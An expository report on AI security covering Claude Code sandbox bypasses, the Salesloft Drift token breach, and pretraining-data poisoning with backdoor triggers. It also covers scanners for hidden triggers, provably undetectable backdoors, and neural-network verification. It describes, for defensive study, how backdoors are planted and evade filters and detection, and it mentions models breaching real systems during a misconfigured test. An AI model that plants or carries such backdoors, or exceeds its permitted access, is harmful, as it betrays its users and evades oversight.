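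A vulnerability number can also be assigned to the wrong software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that limits which sites it may contact. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that for some weeks in late 2025, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it instead. The flaw received a number, but it was listed under a software library inside Claude Code. Guan said most users had never heard of that library. He later found another way around the sandbox, which received no number. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed this one itself, in a version released on 31 March 2026, three days before he reported it. That answers any complaint about speed, but the fix does not help users who are still on an older version and never heard about the flaw.

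Anthropic does assign CVE numbers to some flaws in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) lists one from February 2026 that let an attacker write files outside the permitted folder. According to the entry, users with automatic updates already have the fix, and those who update by hand should do so. The flaw that researchers presented at Black Hat also received a number, but only after several patches.

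Official practice is changing too. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who managed the CVE programme's work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). She has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure. On 28 July Anthropic gained the authority to assign CVE numbers itself, as Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. Much of the official interest, however, is in the flaws that AI finds in other people's software, the subject of the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. A company that can issue numbers still has to decide whether a successful injection against its own agents counts as a flaw or as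 a known limitation of the product.

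## Salesloft Drift: a chatbot breach without deceiving the model

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass likely buyers to sales staff. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. In August 2025 attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. They used the tokens to copy records from Salesforce, a service in which many companies keep information about their own customers. The attackers did not send the chatbot a message in any of the known steps. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data.

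### What a token does, and why Drift held so many

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. To connect Drift to Salesforce, a company's employee logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift a token under a common standard called OAuth, and Drift presents the token with each request. The company never has to give Drift a password, and it can cancel the token without changing anyone's login. But unless the company has set further limits, Salesforce accepts the token from anyone who presents it. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, explains that a stolen token lets a thief bypass passwords and one-time codes because the login has already happened.

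Drift needed tokens because it worked on its own when nobody at the customer's office was logged in. It needed access to the customer database to look up a visitor's company and record the conversation, and some companies had also connected it to their email. Salesloft kept the tokens for all these connections in Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, so one break-in exposed them all. SpecterOps argues that customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, mostly without noticing, because they saw Drift as just an approved app.

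### From the vendor to its customers

The attackers started with Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code. They had access to it between March and June 2025, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up workflows and explored the company's systems. Then they entered Drift's AWS account and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into either account, or why the tokens were there. SpecterOps thinks the code contained keys to AWS, but says it filled gaps in the public story with informed speculation.

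From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat-intelligence staff (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials for further break-ins.

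Customer records contain passwords because people paste them in when they ask for help. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, let website visitors contact it through Drift and managed support requests in Salesforce. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from its logs. The attackers logged in on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next two days counting records and checking how much they could export at once. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

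Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The count does not include passwords to other companies' services that customers may have mentioned, because Cloudflare searched only for its own secrets. Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

An attacker used a credential for the contact chatbot on Cloudflare's website, Drift, to export the company's support history. Drift had no obvious need for access to that history, and a token limited to sales contacts would have protected the support cases. Cloudflare now recommends least privilege for all such connections. Specialist knowledge was not enough to prevent the problem. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* lists the security companies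 Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium among the other victims.

### Revoking the tokens

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, which shut the attackers out of all the customers' Salesforce accounts at once. This came three days too late for Cloudflare, which learned on 23 August that it was a victim and notified its own customers on 2 September. Revocation also did nothing about passwords that the attackers had already copied from the records, so each company had to find and replace those itself.

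The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as stolen.

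Okta, which sells login software, was a target but lost nothing. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. This defence is deterministic and takes little effort. It would probably not have stopped an attacker who sent the requests from Drift's own servers, which these attackers had entered.

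Other companies were less exposed because they had connected Drift to fewer systems or had already shut it down. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct link to Salesforce, and its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April. A product remains a security risk until its last credential stops working, even if nobody uses it. An affected company described by CyberScoop had decided to retire its Drift token, but not until the end of August, because it wanted to be sure that nothing still used it.

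The same company said that Salesloft had passed its security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. Businesses often check their suppliers with such questionnaires, which record what a supplier reports about itself. This one evidently gave no warning about the token store.

SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft denied that a weakness in Drift had caused the thefts and blamed the compromised GitHub account. That may be true of the chatbot's own code, but customers had trusted the whole service, including the cloud account that held their tokens. The repairs Salesloft lists include new credentials, shorter sessions for internal systems, fewer privileges and better logs, none of which concerns a language model.

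### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) founded the startup. Its agents had exploited flaws in other suppliers' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to a draft report reviewed by the Washington Post and summarised in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

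Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both companies' figures can be correct if the 12 hours began when the agents turned to the suppliers' products. The failed attempts suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to attack, but the researchers still got into its systems through those products.

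The two companies disagreed about how serious this was. Cathedral saw a severe gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026, "AI startup founded by former DOGE members says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours"), also reports the view of Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the problem was real and that most companies struggle with it, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

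Stamos's view is the most useful of the three because both companies had an interest in the answer. Cathedral sells protection against such intrusions, and an administration official said three federal agencies had recently hired it. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market less than a month after the story appeared, as Matthews (2026) notes in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

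They also disagreed about whether the test was legitimate. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had accessed only the absolute minimum of data, in line with good research practice. That answer does not address the complaint, since a researcher can read very little and still fail to report all of it. Checking Anthropic's logs could probably settle the matter.

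Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It kept the suppliers' software switched off until they confirmed a repair. Anthropic responded much faster than Cloudflare could, since Cloudflare heard about its breach from its suppliers six days after the data was stolen. But a thief who needs only three and a half minutes to export data could still have finished before Anthropic cut off access.

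### New, amplified and ordinary flaws

One way to test the common claim that AI brings new security risks is to take a flaw in an AI product, imagine an ordinary program in place of the model, and ask how much of the flaw would remain.

The new flaws are the ones that would disappear if ordinary software replaced the model. EchoLeak worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot only because a model treated the text of an email as an instruction. An ordinary search program would only have listed the email.

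Others would remain but do less damage. These amplified flaws are old mistakes that matter more because AI products need wide access to be useful. In a likely example described by Matthews, researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools. They bypassed security checks in software from AWS and found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. Programmers made such mistakes long before language models, but this software exists to give models access to other systems, so a flaw in it can let an attacker reach those systems too. Five of the flaws had public fixes by late November 2026, but many of those reported privately still had none.

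An ordinary flaw is one that would be just as bad without the model. The weaknesses that Cathedral used were ordinary, because any company with the same business software would have had them. A leak involving Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricted access, also came from ordinary flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that an unauthorised group found the model by guessing its online location from the names of earlier models. The group had learned the naming pattern from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The attackers in that breach had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

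Drift was mostly an ordinary breach, although it looks like a case of amplification because a chatbot collected tokens that gave access to hundreds of companies' records. A web form that filed sales enquiries in Salesforce would have needed a similar token, and its maker could have stored it just as badly. Three months later, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) described another supply-chain compromise, at Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their existing customers. Okta said the same controls had protected it both times. An assistant that reads mail, calendars and files for its user would hold more tokens than Drift did, and the same theft from its maker would be worse.

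The Cline incident combined a new flaw, prompt injection, with ordinary flaws in how Cline handled its cache and tokens. Many attacks on agents will probably combine both kinds.

There seems to be no sound count of how many known incidents fall into each group. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its categories don't show whether a flaw depended on a model reading text. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) concerns models that entered real companies' systems because somebody had misconfigured a test. The monitor classifies this entry by the principles at stake, the industry, the people affected and the kind of harm.

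A count would also depend heavily on whether it covered published flaws or organisations that lost data. Prompt injection would make up a large share of published flaws, because researchers report it even when nobody has lost anything. If the count were of organisations, Drift alone could add more victims than all the injections described so far, and classifying it as ordinary or amplified would move hundreds of them from one group to the other.

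Sorting flaws in this way also leaves out attackers' use of AI. Cathedral's agents found ordinary weaknesses quickly. Yildirim mentions a hacker who reportedly used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code against more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100 of them within several weeks. Such attacks can also target a company that has never installed an AI product, and its old, unpatched flaws are more dangerous now than when attackers had to look for them by hand.

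## Poisoned training data: flaws present before deployment

The attacks described so far target finished models connected to other software. An attacker can also start earlier, by planting text in the data a model learns from. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, reported that about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor. Larger models needed no more planted documents than small ones, even though they learn from far more clean text.

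### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. For the two smaller sizes, they also used half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times.

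The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless for reading it. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Some other backdoors, such as one that inserts flaws into code, show up reliably only after further training.

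They measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of a passage, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

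With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

Two smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so that it obeyed harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The success of the second attack depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

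### Why a constant number is worse than a constant percentage

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. With documents as long as those in this experiment, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model, 155,000 for the largest, and six million for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. If the assumption were right, collecting more text would make models harder to poison. When the number of documents needed is constant, collecting more text doesn't give that protection, and it also draws on more websites where an attacker can plant documents.

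It also makes filtering harder. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would stop an attacker who can publish only a few hundred. But an attacker who needs 250 documents to get past the filter can use software to write 25,000 and publish them all.

Anthropic nevertheless thinks the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It says the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into the training set, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The attacker also has to commit first, so the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards.

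Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get text in through the comment sections of other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted comments into saved copies of pages and ran these through the extraction and filtering steps that developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

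0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is feasible with automated posting, though the true number of pages could be much higher. The inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. It is unknown whether such short comments would plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

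### Harmful actions and later training

The 250-document result had three important limits. The backdoor in the main experiment was more a nuisance than a danger, and the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, was small compared with the leading models. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns the model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

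Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used smaller models but addressed the other two limits. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

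They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of a targeted company. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. In these tests, 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, and the agent had completed all the clean training.

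| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The most effective poison was written as ordinary technical prose that described the rule as if documenting how a system behaves, which also makes it harder to filter out. When the poison was written as sample conversations with an agent instead, the 92.7% in the table fell to 3.2%.

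This backdoor is far more dangerous than gibberish, but it took far more poison. At 0.1%, the attacker has to plant about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents with the rare-string trigger. These contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount of poison in the 250-document experiment. In a single training run, the largest model then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The attack still worked occasionally, but these results do not suggest that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

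Evidence conflicts on whether later training removes a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' tests, preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the backdoor almost unchanged. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Both teams used the same public collection of preferences about harmful requests. The results may differ because the second backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which those preferences discourage, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor involved running a command for a particular file path, which the preferences don't cover. If so, clean training is a poor defence against a backdoor whose subject the developer hasn't guessed.

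It is also unclear how a model's size affects whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its rival, found that larger models kept less. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% survived in one with 709 million. The two experiments differed in the behaviour planted, the amount of poison and the later training, and neither can safely be used to predict what would happen in models hundreds of times larger.

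### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually can't examine its training data, so they have to look for backdoors in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that does this, developed at Microsoft. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, especially poisoned examples.

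The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it write whatever comes next under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often repeats the examples that poisoned it, trigger included. The scanner then collects fragments that recur in this output and puts each one in front of some ordinary questions. It scores the fragments on three signs of a trigger:

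- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question that follows it.
- The model's output becomes unusually predictable.
- The answer differs sharply from the one the model gives without the fragment.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

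The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. A false alarm matters less here than in most security scanning because the scanner produces a candidate trigger that a person can test.

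The detection rates apply to a narrow class of backdoors. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who reach a model only over the internet can't use it. The tests covered fixed triggers planted by fine-tuning, and the team planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself. Although the scanner starts without knowing what the backdoor does, its last step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a different behaviour might need its own. The scanner would have difficulty with the gibberish backdoor, because it looks for triggers that make the output more predictable and this one makes it less so. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

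Triggers that are situations instead of strings are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action and wanted to find out when the model would take it, for example once the year was 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had partial success with a less ambitious aim. On a public model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, its method listed phrases about deployment first. None of them set the backdoor off, but they would have shown an investigator where to look. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

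### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods assume that a backdoor leaves some trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a backdoor need not leave a trace that a tester can find by querying the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications.

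Let h be the honestly trained classifier and h̃ the one with the backdoor. A tester T may send either classifier any inputs it likes and choose each one in the light of earlier answers. The backdoor is undetectable in this sense if, for every tester that runs in a feasible amount of time,

|Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts h̃]| ≤ negl(n).

Here n is roughly the length of the attacker's secret key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

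The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The dishonest company builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and the insignificant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal decision. Otherwise, the classifier behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor.

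The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two classifiers differ. Suppose a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and no other method works better. A tester who had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding the backdoor. Even a collection of doctored applications would not help the bank make a new one.

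The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but secure digital signatures require the same assumption, so a bank that rejected it would also have to treat digital signatures as insecure.

An expert who opened the classifier might still notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, for a particular way of training simple networks, in which even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help anyone find the backdoor. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the starting random numbers. Distinguishing these from genuine random numbers would require solving mathematical problems about lattices that cryptographers believe are infeasible. This second result doesn't cover how developers train today's language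 models.

An efficient method that could certify every honestly trained network of this type as safe against small changes to its input would also expose the backdoored ones, since they are not safe. If the assumption about lattices holds, no such method can exist. Slow proofs about particular small networks, such as those used for aircraft collision avoidance, remain possible.

The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this may fail too. Further training can leave a signature backdoor intact, because a dishonest trainer can build the network so that the usual training steps don't change it. Adding random noise to each application before classifying it can destroy the hidden signature, but only if the trainer's changes to the application are small compared with the noise.

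### Controlling how a model is made

The dishonest company in this example controlled the training. Someone who can only plant text on the web is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses attached to them. If a training procedure can teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule for recognizing them too. A rule as hard to learn as a signature scheme can't be planted this way, because the model couldn't learn it either. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which are missing when nobody suspects a backdoor.

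Kaneko's proof leaves some other routes open, such as poisoned texts that an attacker has optimised to suit a secret rule. But Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors enter through the weights or the random numbers used in training, and a developer can guard and record both. They suggest that an outside company doing the training could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure. The client would have to supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them jointly. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It also doesn't suit the many clients who hire a specialist because they don't know exactly which procedure they want.

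Controls that rely on records take less work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list several, including tracking where data came from, signing datasets and signing the finished model files. A provenance record lists each document's source, its collection date and a hash of its contents. Hashes would stop the attack in which someone buys a listed web domain and replaces its pages, because the new pages would not match, but they would not stop a malicious comment that was already on the page when the developer first collected it. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, but doing so loses some of the variety that makes web text useful.

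A signature on a model file shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose a doctored copy of a well-known model, much as signed release records can expose poisoned software packages. But a developer who had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the resulting model in good faith, and every user's check would succeed. If the signature also covers the data record, the training code and the random numbers, an auditor can examine how the developer made the model. The auditor still has to trust that the record is true or repeat the training, which few can afford for a large model.

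Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run and to limit what the agent may do. These safeguards work the same way whether a harmful command comes from a backdoor or a prompt injection, and they don't require anyone to find the backdoor's trigger. A provenance record is most useful after someone has found a trigger, because the developer can then look up which models were trained on the poisoned pages, including models built on earlier ones, and withdraw or retrain them. Without the record, the developer would have to suspect every model trained since the pages appeared.

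## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

Undetectable backdoors limit what anyone can certify about neural networks in general, but researchers can still prove properties of particular small networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of neural networks from an early prototype of the system. Each proof covers every input in a stated range, including any that an attacker might choose.

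### What the networks do

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft on how to avoid another one, the intruder. It can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict and may stay on course, or advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The developers trained 45 networks to reproduce a lookup table of correct advice, with one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose safe vertical separation.

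Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder (ρ), its direction (θ), its heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the two speeds (v_own and v_int). It returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The network has 300 units between its inputs and outputs, arranged in six layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

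Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The third is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Written as a formula, with s for the scores, this is

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s(clear) > min[s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)].

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The researchers' software, Reluplex, searched for an input that satisfied the first line but violated the second. It showed that none existed for any of the 42 networks they checked.

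Not every property applied to every network, so the ten properties gave 171 problems. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out on five. One counterexample showed a network disagreeing with the lookup table, which the researchers said retraining would fix. The other 35 all broke the second property, which is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers looked into these and decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification.

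The proved properties are also modest. The third covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting, unless they are at different heights. The proof rules out a gross error at that moment but does not show that the advice prevents collisions. Showing that would require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that used such models.

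### Why the search can take so long

A ReLU unit is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could quickly find any violation. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states.

A problem with many combinations can still be easy if some method can skip nearly all of them. Katz and colleagues therefore proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and finding such a method for one NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them.

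Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit is enough to compute

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for a clause equals 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. "Not C" is computed as 1 − C. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the total can reach n. The total can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A network's inputs can normally take values between 0 and 1, so additional units force each input close to one or the other. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

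The result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex at first lets units break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases, one for each of its states, only after correcting that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

### Combining bounds with splitting

A network with two units is enough to show how newer verifiers work. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

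y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the specification requires y never to exceed 2.5. The approach that needs the least computation works out the range of each part separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, which ReLU turns into a range from 0 to 1. So y is at most 2 + 1 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The two units cannot reach their maximums together, because the first reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and the second reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0.

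Splitting the problem in two gives a better answer:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is active, and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit returns zero, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is less than 2.

The output therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the specification. The true maximum is exactly 2, which the network reaches when x₁ = 1.

A verifier can also improve the bound without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of the second unit gives

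y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

This bound is tighter than 3 because it accounts for how both units depend on the same inputs. It is just tight enough to prove the specification. If the limit had been 2.2, the verifier would also have had to split.

The line allows outputs that the network can't produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such a proof is still sound because if every output in the larger set satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce. But a violation in the larger set doesn't show that the network can violate the property, just as the bound of 3 did not mean that the network could exceed 2.5.

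Modern verifiers alternate between the two techniques. They compute linear bounds for the whole range of inputs and usually also try ordinary attacks, in case a counterexample is easy to find. If neither gives an answer, they split the problem, either by considering each state of a unit that could be in either one or by dividing the range of an input, and compute new bounds for each part. They continue until they have proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. They never report a false property as proved, but they may fail to reach an answer.

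### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the main track's 24 sets of problems.

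| Problem set | Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| ViT | Recognising images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | Recognising signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Recognising images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
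| TinyImageNet | Recognising images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 | Recognising images | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

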